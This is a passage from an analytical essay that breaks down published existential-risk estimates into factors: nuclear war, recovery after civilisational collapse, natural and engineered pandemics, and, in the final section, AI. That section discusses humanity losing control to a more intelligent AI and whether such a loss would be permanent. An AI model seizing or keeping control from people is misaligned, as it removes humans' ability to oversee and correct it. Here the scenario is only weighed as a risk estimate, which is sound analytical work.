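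80,000 Hours has since dropped the tenfold ratio. It now guesses that knock-on effects are no more likely than direct ones to cause an existential catastrophe, and puts the total at around 0.01%, because a war could raise or lower later risks. Survivors might be more vulnerable, or they might be more careful, and slower technological progress might give them more time to deal with new threats. A war could also weaken liberal democracies just before some technology permanently fixed the world's values, but 80,000 Hours considers such a lock-in very unlikely.

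80,000 Hours' current total for existential risk from nuclear war is 0.01%, a tenth of Ord's. It puts the chance of a war that kills over a tenth of humanity at 10%. If we take such a war as the event, the probability that it leads to existential catastrophe is 0.01% ÷ 10% = 0.1%, compared with Ord's 2%. So 80,000 Hours thinks a very large nuclear war is about twice as likely as Ord does, but about a twentieth as likely to end humanity's potential.

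That 0.1% also limits the probabilities that 80,000 Hours can consistently give to collapse and non-recovery. If such a war has a 10% chance of causing a collapse, the probability of non-recovery can be at most 1%. If the probability of non-recovery is 10%, as Ord assumes, the chance that such a war causes a collapse can be at most 1%. The guide gives no separate probability of collapse, so it is consistent with either combination.

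### The spread of published totals

Other published totals range much more widely. The lowest in the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison is Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.005%. The highest, 1.58% from 2021 work by Michael Aird, is over 300 times as large. The tournament's own medians and the 1% from the 2008 conference survey lie in between. Aird's earlier database adds a 2017 figure from Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, one from the futurist Alexey Turchin, and two by Peter McIntyre and David Denkenberger whose factors are given.

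| Estimate | What it measures | Figure | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or unrecovered collapse within 100 years | 0.005% | Collapse and its permanent outcome defined separately |
| 80,000 Hours, current | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.01% | Chance of war stated; the rest implied |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% | Stated in an interview: 5% × 2% |
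| Todd, 2017 | "Civilization-ending" nuclear war in the next century | 0.3% or more | None recorded by Aird |
| Turchin, 2008 | Extinction from nuclear war or a doomsday machine this century | About 1% | None recorded by Aird |
| Aird, 2021 | Nuclear contribution to existential risk by 2100 | 1.58% | None given with the figure |
| McIntyre, 2016 | Loss of humanity's future potential | 0.6–6% | Stated: 2–20% × 30% |
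| Denkenberger, 2018 | Loss of future potential, per year | 0.29% | Stated: yearly chance of war × surveyed impact |

The lowest and highest figures in the Institute's comparison, 0.005% and 1.58%, deserve little weight as they stand. Pamlin and Armstrong, who give the 0.005%, call their probabilities placeholders for later work to improve. They also write that none of their twelve risks is likely to lead directly to an "infinite impact", meaning extinction or a collapse into great suffering without recovery. Their figure is therefore probably more sensitive to the chance of recovery than Ord's. The Institute describes the 1.58% as an "extrapolated median" of nuclear risk's contribution to total existential risk, so it may include the effect of nuclear war on other hazards, which Ord excluded.

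Grilo's estimate is far lower than all of these, with a yearly extinction risk that adds up to about 1 in 2 billion by 2100. He also doubts that extinction through nuclear war would usually be an existential catastrophe, since another intelligent species might evolve. That possibility makes no difference under Ord's definition, which concerns humanity's potential. But a reader who agrees with Grilo would have to multiply the chance of direct extinction by the chance that such an extinction would be an existential catastrophe.

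Denkenberger's figure looks like the most alarming in the table, since 0.29% per year adds up to about 20% by 2100. He took a yearly chance of war from earlier research and multiplied it by the answers to a survey of 31 researchers, of whom seven replied, himself included. His own estimate is lower. Anders Sandberg adapted the same model and got 0.051% per year. (80,000 Hours prints the two rates as 0.30% and 0.10%, but its totals to 2100 match the figures in Aird's database, which are the ones to use.)

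Denkenberger and McIntyre also estimated how much a nuclear war would reduce humanity's long-term potential on average, which is different from the probability that it would cause an existential catastrophe. An estimate of 30% could describe a war that was certain to make the long-term future 30% worse or one with a 30% chance of destroying humanity's potential completely, but only the second is an existential risk of 30%. McIntyre wrote his estimate for an earlier 80,000 Hours guide. In the current version, the stated chance of war has risen from 2–20% to 20–50%, while the total risk has fallen from 0.6–6% to 0.01%. Some of that fall may reflect a change of mind about what would follow a war. But McIntyre's 30% may include futures that are merely worse, so it can't be used in place of Ord's 2%.

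## Choosing a probability of non-recovery after a collapse

After the chance of collapse, the remaining factor is r, the probability that the survivors and their descendants never recover. Ord had come across opinions ranging from 0.1% to 90%, which leaves almost every value open. He told Wiblin and colleagues that there was very little information on the subject and that he was not an expert on it.

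In the interview, Ord leaned towards recovery mainly because civilisation has developed independently more than five times, which made it hard for him to believe that it would have only a 10% chance of coming back. This is an argument against the pessimists' value of 90% for r, but it does not show that r is as low as the 10% he later gave as his working assumption.

Koehler suggested another reason for optimism: people without civilisation would face only the natural hazards that their ancestors survived. Ord roughly agreed, though he noted that a world ruined by extreme warming, for example, might be more dangerous than the ancestral one. He also pointed out that a collapsed society would not stay collapsed for ever. Either it would recover or it would eventually die out, so r is the chance that extinction comes first. It has two parts:

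r = a + (1 − a) × b

Here a is the chance that the survivors die out within about a generation, and b is the chance that their descendants never rebuild if the survivors last that long. If a is 2% and b is 8%, then r is 2% + (98% × 8%), or about 9.8%. Luisa Rodriguez studied the two parts separately.

### Surviving the first decades

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), Rodriguez defined a collapse as the failure of almost all the world's critical systems at once for more than six months. Those systems include industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. This is much milder than Ord's return to the world of 15,000 years ago. She then considered three catastrophes:

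| Share of people who die | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

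The mildest case might be a limited pandemic, which Rodriguez doubted would cause a collapse. The middle case resembles a global nuclear winter, and the worst combines a more severe winter with biological weapons. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate.

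Rodriguez expected survivors to live at first on food and supplies left by the dead. This "grace period" would give them time to learn to farm and fish, and it would last longer if there were fewer survivors. In an interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she estimated that existing stocks would feed half the world's population for a week or two, but could feed 1% of it for years.

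One discouraging historical example is the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 men, stranded in the Arctic, slowly died because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez replied that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food. In her mildest case, she expected at least 50 million of them to have the skills and resources to carry on.

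Her most useful argument is a calculation about scattered groups. Suppose 8 million people (about 0.1% of humanity) survive, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of groups.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 92% |
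| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |

The two high figures require a 99% chance that a population of 100,000 or a million leaves essentially no survivors, which Rodriguez found implausible. A 99% chance is more plausible for smaller groups, but there are so many of them that at least one will almost certainly survive. She estimated that the minimum needed to repopulate the Earth is between 100 and 1,000 people.

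But in her worst case, if the 800,000 survivors live in groups of 10,000, there are only 80 groups, and the chance of extinction is again 45%.

The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that groups fail independently, as Rodriguez acknowledged. Suppose there is a 1% chance of something that kills every group, such as a disease that travels with the survivors. With 800 groups, the chance of extinction is then 1% + (99% × 0.03%) = 1.03%, about 32 times as high as before, and adding more groups can't reduce it below 1%. The size of a therefore depends mainly on the chance that a shared cause kills every group, which the calculation leaves out.

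### What the extinction study leaves out

Rodriguez estimated only *a*. Her study excluded permanent technological stagnation, unrecoverable dystopia and slower routes to extinction, such as a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation that leave people too weak to survive the next natural disaster.

Other writers have nevertheless quoted Rodriguez's calculation as though it covered all of the existential risk. One forum writer reported that with 800,000 survivors, the probability of extinction exceeds 1 in 5,000 only under very pessimistic assumptions, such as the survivors forming about 80 groups that each have at least a 90% chance of dying out. A commenter objected that Rodriguez had considered only fairly direct paths to extinction, while the post was about existential risk, which is broader. The writer agreed to revise the post.

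Using her result as r would amount to setting b to zero. Including a in r also risks counting it twice. If the estimate of direct extinction already covers famine and the other immediate consequences of a war, it includes much of a, and r should include only b.

### Rebuilding before a natural extinction

Rodriguez addressed b in a draft she wrote between October 2019 and April 2020 and published more than two years later. She imagined survivors whose descendants lose both industry and farming, and compared how long those descendants would need to rebuild with how long they might have before a natural disaster killed them all.

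If recovery and extinction each have a constant chance of happening in any year, the chance that extinction comes first is

b = T ÷ (T + E)

where T is the average time to recovery and E is the average time to extinction. The percentages in her draft fit this formula, apart from small rounding differences. For example, if rebuilding takes 10,000 years on average and natural extinction 870,000, then b is 10,000 ÷ 880,000, or about 1.1%.

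The yearly extinction rates come from a 2019 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall. They concluded that the natural extinction risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year, and probably below 1 in 87,000, because *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. The longer record of the whole genus *Homo* suggests a rate below 1 in 870,000. Rodriguez used 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 870,000. The table adds 1 in 87,000 and shows b for each rate.

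| Average time to rebuild | Extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 3,700 years | 21% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 years | 42% | 10% | 1% |
| 33,000 years | 70% | 28% | 4% |
| 300,000 years | 96% | 78% | 26% |

Rodriguez guessed that rebuilding would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic case. She combined those times with the lowest extinction rate to get her headline chance of recovery, 97% to 99.99%. With the highest rate, the chance of recovery in her table is as low as 32%.

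The highest rate is too pessimistic for a best guess because it is close to the maximum that the record allows. But the lowest may be too optimistic. The genus *Homo* survived the extinction of all but one of its species, but humanity now has no sister species to carry on the genus, and the survivors of a collapse might also live in a damaged climate.

When Rodriguez published the draft, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. She also said she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely, but did not say by how much. Her main reason was that extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures would not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

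The bottom row of the table gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If there is a 10% chance that warming delays recovery by an average of 300,000 years, and recovery otherwise takes 10,000 years, then at the lowest extinction rate b is (10% × 26%) + (90% × 1%) = 3.5%, about three times its value without the warming.

Population growth is a much smaller obstacle. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that at the fastest rate in history, about 2.2% a year, a population could recover from a 90% loss in roughly a century. At the slower pace of farming societies, it would take about 240 years. Recovering from a 99.99% loss would take 960 years at that slower pace, because the population would have to grow tenfold four times.

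### Base rates from farming and industry

Ord's argument from history works only for the first stage of recovery, from no civilisation to farming and cities. Suppose ten isolated regions each had the same independent chance of developing civilisation, and the chance that at least one would do so was only 10%. Each region's chance would then be about 1%, and the chance that five or more succeeded would be about 1 in 33 million. Civilisation appeared at least five times, so the 10% figure looks far too low.

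But the regions were not independent. Farming began in several places within about 5,000 years, after the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago. The leading explanation Rodriguez gives is that domesticating plants required a stable, temperate climate. If that is right, the chance of a suitable climate could have been 10%, with several civilisations almost certain to arise once it arrived, so five successes would be unsurprising. The record therefore supports optimism about farming only if the climate stays suitable, and a nuclear winter would disrupt the climate for much less time than extreme warming would.

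The second stage is harder to judge because, as Wiblin pointed out to Ord, there has been only one industrial revolution. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it may seem, because Britain's inventions spread through a connected world before anyone else had time to industrialise independently. Historians would therefore expect to see only one independent case even if industrialising were easy. Rodriguez also describes possible near misses in the Roman Empire and in Song dynasty China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery by the 12th century. Some historians think either could have industrialised, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, colonies, high wages and a culture of invention.

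Rodriguez's best guess for the average time from farming to industry was 10,000 years. She also considered the possibility that Britain was lucky and had only a 10% chance of industrialising as early as it did, which would raise the average to about 90,000 years. With that average and no allowance for what survivors would inherit, the formula gives a b of 9% at the lowest extinction rate and 51% at the middle one.

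Her lower estimates depend on the survivors having a head start. She thought that books, tools, scrap metal, knowledge and institutions would let them rebuild 3 to 90 times faster than the first time. Part of that speedup is a five- to tenfold gain from surviving institutions and values, which she called very speculative.

Some readers thought she had been too cautious. One commenter estimated that hunter-gatherers with diagrams and artefacts to copy could rebuild an industrial society in about 200 years, which would make b about 0.02% at the lowest extinction rate. Others replied that modern society has already used the most accessible fossil fuels and phosphate rock. One worried that costlier resources might prevent industrialisation rather than just delay it, because people would stay poor if output never grew faster than population. The formula for b leaves out this possibility, since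 it assumes that society would eventually recover if nothing killed everyone first. A 5% chance of a permanent trap would add roughly five percentage points to b.

The philosopher William MacAskill gave a quick estimate of how much coal matters to recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to a forum writer quoting from memory, he put the chance of recovery at 95% with coal and 90% without it, so r would be 5% or 10%. The 10% figure, which applies if the coal has gone by the time of the collapse, matches Ord's estimate.

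These estimates do not all use the same definition of recovery. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that the term has no standard definition and proposes defining it as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. Rodriguez's calculation covers a return to industry. Under either definition, humanity could recover and still fail to fulfil its potential, because the rebuilt civilisation might collapse again. An analyst who counts that second collapse as part of r should not also count it as a separate hazard.

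### Could another species replace humanity?

Grilo's view that another intelligent species might evolve after human extinction rests on a short calculation. For a repeat of the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, he put the chance that none would evolve at 0.0513%. The steps are:

1. The last such extinction was 66 million years ago. Grilo took this as the average time an intelligent species needs to evolve afterwards, and also as the average gap between such extinctions.
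2. The two averages are equal, so there is a 50% chance that an intelligent species evolves before the next mass extinction. He therefore doubled the average wait to 132 million years.
3. He assumed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years.
4. If evolution has a constant chance of succeeding in any year, the chance of waiting longer than that is e^(−1,000 ÷ 132) = e^(−7.58), or 0.0513%.

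The doubling is more cautious than his assumptions require. If the yearly chance of success is constant, evolution makes no cumulative progress that another mass extinction could undo. Without the doubling, the result would be about 1 in 3.8 million.

Much larger errors could come from the inputs. One critic expected the Earth to become uninhabitable for intelligent life in 100 to 500 million years. With the average wait still at 132 million years, the chance that no successor evolves would be 47% if the Earth has 100 million years left and 2.3% if it has 500 million. The 66 million years also comes from a single case, and according to some theories human intelligence was an evolutionary accident, perhaps a product of sexual selection. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that it was an accident that would never be repeated gets a chance of no successor just above 10%, almost regardless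 of the rest of the calculation.

The 0.0513% applies after extinction, when nobody is left to recover, so it is not a value for r. It matters only to readers who, unlike Ord, would count a successor species as recovery. For them, it lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by both routes, provided that unrecovered collapses also end in extinction. Ord's nuclear figure would then fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2 million. Grilo does not apply the argument to extinction caused by advanced AI.

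### Values to use for r

Few people have published a direct estimate of r. In *What's the likelihood of irrecoverable civilizational collapse if 90% of the population dies?*, simeon_c (2022) asked forum users for a rough figure, but none of the three comments gave a number. In *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, Will Aldred (2022) treated the chance of scientific, technological and economic recovery as close to 100% if 90% of people die. The percentages given by commenters on that post were for whether a rebuilt society would have better or worse values, so they can't be used for r.

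For a collapse that destroys industry worldwide, 10% is a reasonable starting value, with 1% and 50% as alternatives. The 1% figure assumes that rebuilding takes 10,000 years at the lowest natural extinction rate. The 50% figure uses the middle rate and allows for the possibility that Britain was lucky and that survivors would have little head start. With Ord's other nuclear factors unchanged, 1% gives a total risk of 0.055% and 50% gives 0.3%. A value closer to 1% suits a milder collapse, such as six months without working power grids.

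| Value of r | Source | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | Aldred | 90% of people die; recovery means science, technology and the economy |
| 0.01–3% | Rodriguez, lowest extinction rate | Survivors last the first generation but lose farming and industry; only natural hazards threaten them |
| 1–68% | Rodriguez, highest extinction rate | The same, with natural extinction about as likely as the record allows |
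| 5% | MacAskill, as recalled by a forum writer | Survivors have accessible coal |
| 10% | MacAskill, as recalled by a forum writer | Survivors have no accessible coal |
| 10% | Ord's working assumption | A collapse caused by a hazard such as nuclear war or a supervolcanic eruption; threshold unclear |
| Probably below 50% | Aird, in *Why I’m less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* | A major collapse that may include New Zealand; recovery is economic and technological |
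| 0.1% and 90% | The extremes Ord described to Wiblin and colleagues | No common definition of collapse or recovery |

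## Recovering the factors behind pandemic figures

Ord's pandemic estimates are harder to factor than his nuclear one. He gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and natural pandemics 1 in 10,000. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he split his nuclear and AI figures into two factors, but for biology he gave reasons for his estimates without splitting them. He repeated the 1 in 30 figure in his 2024 talk, again without splitting it. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, a blog series on estimates he considers too high, examined each argument in the pandemic chapter of Ord's book and concluded that Ord had not properly supported either number.

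Secrecy may partly explain why the factors are missing. Wiblin asked Ord how much he had to hold back when writing about the worst biological threats, and Ord answered "Quite a lot." He added that readers should not simply trust people who say they have heard frightening things. But a rough probability of a catastrophic release does not help anyone plan one, so secrecy can't be the full explanation.

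### Why natural pandemics get 1 in 10,000

Ord starts from humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of wiping humans out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. At 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be 82%. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the total natural risk can't be much higher than 1 in 10,000 per century. Modern travel and crowding have raised the risk from disease, while antibiotics and knowledge of germs have lowered it. He guessed that the risk was still roughly the same.

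In a passage of the book that Thorstad quotes, Ord writes that most of the remaining existential risk from natural pandemics would come from permanent collapse. He has published nothing else about how either pandemic figure divides between extinction and collapse. His claim weakens the argument from survival, because civilisation did not exist for nearly all of those 2,000 centuries, so the record limits the chance of extinction much more tightly than the chance of collapse. Thorstad complains that Ord names collapse as the main danger but gives no argument for its probability.

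A reader can still work backwards from the 1 in 10,000 figure to an implied chance of collapse. If all of that risk came from collapse, and the non-recovery probability r were Ord's usual 10%, the chance of a natural pandemic causing a collapse this century would be 0.01% ÷ 10% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. It would be 1 in 100 if r were 1%, and 1 in 5,000 if r were 50%.

Thorstad also doubts that 10,000 reruns of COVID-19 would produce even one existential catastrophe. In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes replied that the reruns should cover natural pandemics in general, some of which might be far deadlier. The two are therefore conditioning on different events. Ord's list of the worst cases has three pandemics that each killed very roughly 5–10% of the world's population: the Black Death, the diseases that Europeans took to the Americas, and the 1918 flu. Three in about seven centuries suggests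 a 35% chance of at least one per century. Given at least one such pandemic, the implied probability of existential catastrophe is 0.01% ÷ 35%, or about 1 in 3,500.

### Why engineered pandemics get 1 in 30

The engineered figure is more than 300 times the natural one, mainly because of intent. Natural selection favours diseases that spread, and killing the host often gets in the way. A person designing a weapon may want as many deaths as possible. Ord described three sources of risk to Wiblin and colleagues:

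- scientists who make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and might let one escape;
- states that develop biological weapons;
- small groups or cults that want to kill everyone.

He thinks altered natural diseases add little risk, because they would still have great difficulty killing everyone. Small groups have the worst intentions and the fewest resources, but he guessed that they would contribute more risk than states over the century. Techniques that once needed a leading scientist soon become simple enough for students, so the number of people who could attempt an attack may grow by a factor of thousands or millions.

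Wider access raises the chance of the event, and the intent to kill everyone raises the chance that no one survives it. Accidents may be more likely than attacks but less likely to kill everyone. In *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, 80,000 Hours considers a disastrous accident more likely than a mass attack, but suspects that deliberate misuse is more dangerous overall because an attacker would try to maximise the harm.

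Ord and Thorstad also disagree about how common such intentions are. The book's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that Ord says sought to destroy humanity. Thorstad says the research record shows that it did not. He adds that evidence of a motive would not show that better technology will supply the means.

### What 1 in 30 implies

Let p be the chance of at least one civilisation-threatening engineered pandemic in the next hundred years. Ord sets no threshold for such an event, but *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* has a suitable one, a harm large enough to set off a chain of events that could lead to collapse and then to extinction or permanent ruin. The probability of existential catastrophe given such a pandemic is then 3.3% ÷ p.

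| p | Implied conditional probability | Minimum chance of direct extinction if r is 10% | What a reader must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 63% | Such a pandemic is as unlikely as Ord's full-scale nuclear war, but would end humanity's potential two times out of three |
| 10% | 33% | 26% | It would do so one time in three, and usually by killing everyone |
| 20% | 17% | 7% | It would do so one time in six, and collapse could account for more than half of that |
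| 33% | 10% | 0% | There is a one in three chance of such a pandemic, but humanity keeps its potential nine times out of ten |

The third column assumes that every pandemic with survivors causes a collapse, which makes the contribution from collapse as large as possible. In the 20% row, the chance of direct extinction, d, must then satisfy d + (1 − d) × 10% = 16.7%, so d is 7.4%. A higher r would lower the required chance of direct extinction. At r = 50%, only the top row still requires a chance of direct extinction above zero, and its minimum falls to 33%.

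Whatever the value of p, Ord's figures imply that a civilisation-threatening engineered pandemic is more likely than a full-scale nuclear war to end humanity's potential once it has happened. Since p can't exceed 100%, the conditional probability for the pandemic is at least 3.3%, compared with Ord's 2% for a full-scale nuclear war. His ranking of engineered pandemics above nuclear war therefore doesn't depend only on how likely each event is.

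Taking p from another source may give an impossible result. 80,000 Hours reports tournament medians of about 1–3% for a biological catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Dividing Ord's 3.3% by those figures gives a non-recovery probability above 100%, so he must consider such catastrophes more likely than the forecasters do.

Ord's working assumption for "many risks" is that collapse is ten times as likely as direct extinction and is permanent one time in ten. Applying it here would narrow the table. Direct extinction would make up half of the 3.3%, or about 1.7%, and the chance of an engineered pandemic causing a collapse would be about 17%. Since the two outcomes exclude each other, p would have to be at least 18%, which rules out the first two rows. But his examples were nuclear war and supervolcanic eruptions, and a weapon designed to kill everyone could easily have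 a different ratio of collapse to extinction.

According to one forum user, Ord said in a private discussion that his high biological figure partly reflects the chance of a collapse with no recovery. This is hearsay and includes no numbers. It fits what he wrote about natural pandemics, but his published reasons for the engineered figure are mostly about people trying to kill everyone. This account is too weak to justify choosing one row over another.

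### Three models with stated factors

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) makes three estimates to compare the value of preventing extinction with that of ordinary biosecurity work. The first reuses the medians from the 2008 conference survey, such as 2% for engineered pandemics, which came without factors. The other two estimates come from models that include factors.

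Their second model covers research on potential pandemic pathogens:

1. A risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance of an accident in the United States starting a global pandemic at 0.002–0.1% per year.
2. The assessment judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the figure.
3. They assumed that the United States does a quarter of such research and multiplied by four, which gave 0.016–0.8% per year worldwide.
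4. They gave each such pandemic a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" calls its 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary" and intends it to be very conservative. The figure includes cases where civilisation permanently collapses, so it corresponds to the full probability of existential catastrophe given a pandemic, not to r, the probability of non-recovery. One reason to expect a low value is that the deadliest outbreak in the Gryphon assessment killed 80 million people, about 1% of humanity, although other researchers have suggested up to a billion deaths.

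The third model extrapolates from past violence. In data on chemical and biological terrorism, the chance that an attack kills more than a given number of people is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so attacks a hundred times as deadly are ten times as rare. If the pattern continued, about 1 attack in 71,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack per year and a 10% chance that an attack this deadly would eventually lead to extinction, through the breakdown of society or other indirect effects. For wars the decline is slightly slower, so about 1 in 10,000 would kill that many. They assumed a new war every two years, with biological weapons responsible for a tenth of the deadliest ones, and the same 10% chance of extinction.

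| Route | Event | Chance of event per century | Conditional probability | Total per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Global pandemic from an accident or misuse | 1.6–55% | 0.01% | 0.00016–0.008% |
| Terrorism | Attack kills more than 5 billion | 0.14% | 10% | 0.014% |
| War | Biological warfare kills more than 5 billion | 0.05% | 10% | 0.005% |

At the top of the range for research, the total is higher than the product of the two factors because a century might contain several such pandemics. Terrorism and war are separate routes, so their total is the sum of the two results, 0.019% or about 1 in 5,300, although Millett and Snyder-Beattie present them as the two ends of a range.

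Each model differs from Ord's estimate in a different factor. The research model's upper figure of 55% for the event is higher than any p in the earlier table, and its total is low because of the 1 in 10,000 factor. The model also mainly covers the source of risk that Ord thinks adds least. In the terrorism and war model, the event itself is too unlikely to give Ord's 3.3%. Even if every attack or war that killed 5 billion people ended humanity's potential, the total would be only 0.19%, about a seventeenth of his figure. To reach 3.3%, a reader would have to believe that biological disasters on roughly that scale are many times more likely than one would estimate from past violence.

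The 10% in the third model is the closest figure here to a non-recovery probability, since 5 billion deaths could leave more than 2 billion survivors. But it is an assumption, and it covers only cases where the survivors eventually die out. The extrapolation is also least reliable at the very high death tolls that matter most here. With a world population of 7.5 billion, the formula implies that about four in five attacks that kill over 5 billion people would kill more people than exist.

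Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their history-based models leave out technology that puts advanced biological weapons within many more people's reach, which they consider the primary source of future risk. Such technology is also Ord's main reason for worrying about small groups. The low totals therefore don't refute his 1 in 30, but they don't support it either. Thorstad thinks even these totals have little credible evidence behind them.

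### A five-step estimate of extinction

One critic of *The Precipice* built a much lower estimate by asking what would have to go wrong, in order, for an engineered pandemic to kill everyone this century:

1. A pathogen capable of causing human extinction is biologically possible (1%).
2. Making it becomes feasible within the century (10%).
3. Somebody produces and releases it (20%).
4. The public-health response fails in every major country (10%).
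5. Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late (10%).

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Their product is 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is about 17,000 times as large. The critic converted words such as "unlikely" into round numbers and asked readers not to take those numbers very seriously.

If the event is the release of such a pathogen, the first three steps give P(event) = 0.02% and the last two give a conditional probability of 1%. Even if extinction were certain after a release, the total would be only 1 in 5,000, so most of the disagreement with Ord must again be about P(event).

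The critic's best argument concerns the last two steps. Ord says that as more people gain access to biotechnology, the chance that one of them is malicious grows. But wider access also adds people who work on detecting and curing disease, and far more researchers want to prevent disease than to cause it. A reader who accepts Ord's view of rising access might therefore still give a lower conditional probability.

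The first step drew the strongest objection. A commenter with a background in biosecurity agreed that causing extinction directly with a pandemic would currently be extremely hard, but called the claim that no such pathogen is possible "oddly strong". Evolution's failure to produce one does not show that one is physically impossible, and the commenter expected people to get much better at searching through possible pathogens over the next hundred years. Raising the first step from 1% to 50% gives a total of 1 in 10,000, the same as Ord's figure for natural pandemics. The commenter also thought the critic was wrong to doubt that anyone would want such weapons, since states have put great effort into weapons meant to spread widely and kill civilians.

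Another commenter warned that a single chain of steps can miss other routes to the same outcome. Collapse is one such route. The critic thought famine or war very unlikely to kill the survivors of a pandemic, but did not include the chance that the survivors never rebuild. If engineered pandemics had even a 1% chance of causing a collapse this century and r were 10%, that route would add 0.1%, which is 500 times the critic's whole estimate of 1 in 500,000. That estimate therefore covers only direct extinction, and dividing it by p would not give the conditional existential probability that Ord's figure implies.

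### Developments since the book

In his 2024 talk, Ord called the change in pandemic risk "mixed" and gave no new number. Some of the developments he described affect how bad a pandemic would be. Companies produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, much faster than experts had expected. Better air filtration could slow the spread of an unfamiliar disease, and genetic monitoring could detect it. But health agencies performed worse than he had expected, and the public's initial unity soon gave way to political division. His main concern about the likelihood of a pandemic was that AI language models could help malicious people learn to make and release dangerous pathogens.

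80,000 Hours describes a December 2024 report in which 38 scientists warned about "mirror life", synthetic organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Nobody can make such organisms yet, but it might become possible in less than a decade. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that contaminated soil could remain deadly. Most pandemics would leave farmland and buildings usable, which is a reason to expect survivors to recover. After a mirror-bacteria disaster they might have no safe place to farm, so a reader who takes the possibility seriously should raise both r and the chance of direct extinction. The effect on p is less clear, because many of the scientists had been working towards mirror bacteria and now argue against creating them.

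## Finding what published AI figures assume about permanence

Ord split his AI figure into two factors, as he did for nuclear war, but the factors are different. He told Wiblin and colleagues that people have about a 50% chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity in the next hundred years. If they do, he sees an 80% chance that humanity comes through the transition still in charge of its future, and so a 20% chance that it does not. Multiplying 50% by 20% gives the 10% in his table.

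The first nuclear factor is the chance of a disaster, while the first AI factor is the chance of an invention that might turn out well. The 20% covers both the chance of an AI disaster, meaning a loss of human control, and the chance that it lasts.

### What Ord's 20% includes

Ord introduced his second factor as the chance that "we lose our whole potential". If people lost control to AI and later won it back, they would not have lost their whole potential, so the 20% leaves that case out. It is therefore already a product of two things, the chance of losing control and the permanence probability. Ord gave a number for neither, and many pairs fit:

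| Chance of losing control, given AI more intelligent than humanity | Permanence probability | Chance of losing control and regaining it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 80% | 5% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% |

If all of Ord's 20% comes from losses of control, the permanence probability must be at least 20%, because the chance of losing control can't exceed 100%.

This is why his AI estimate has no separate recovery factor like the r in his nuclear one. Suppose a reader thinks people would reverse half of all losses of control, and so halves Ord's 10% to 5%. That is correct if Ord had the top row in mind. If he had the third row in mind, he already assumed that people would reverse half, so the figure should stay at 10%.

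Ord's reasons for the 20% mostly concern the chance of losing control. He said that the people trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. He said little about whether a loss of control would last. His most relevant remark was that an AI that had built up the power of a nation state would be almost impossible to eradicate.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk." An AI that went badly wrong might keep people alive because they would be the most interesting thing available to it, but their future would serve its goals instead of their own. Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe. About half of his nuclear figure seems to be direct extinction, which is irreversible. He gave no such division for AI, so an unknown share of his 10% AI figure depends on survivors never regaining control.

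Ord said that someone who put the AI risk at 2% would not be very far from his own view, because little evidence is needed to shift such an uncertain estimate by a factor of five. With the first factor at 50%, a total of 2% requires a second factor of 4%. If Ord assumed that every loss of control would be permanent, a reader could reach that 4% by lowering only the probability of permanence, from 100% to 20%.

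### Which AI outcomes the 10% covers

Aird's list of five kinds of AI disaster raises a further problem, because they need not be equally permanent. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he offers three readings of the 1 in 10:

- it covers all five kinds together;
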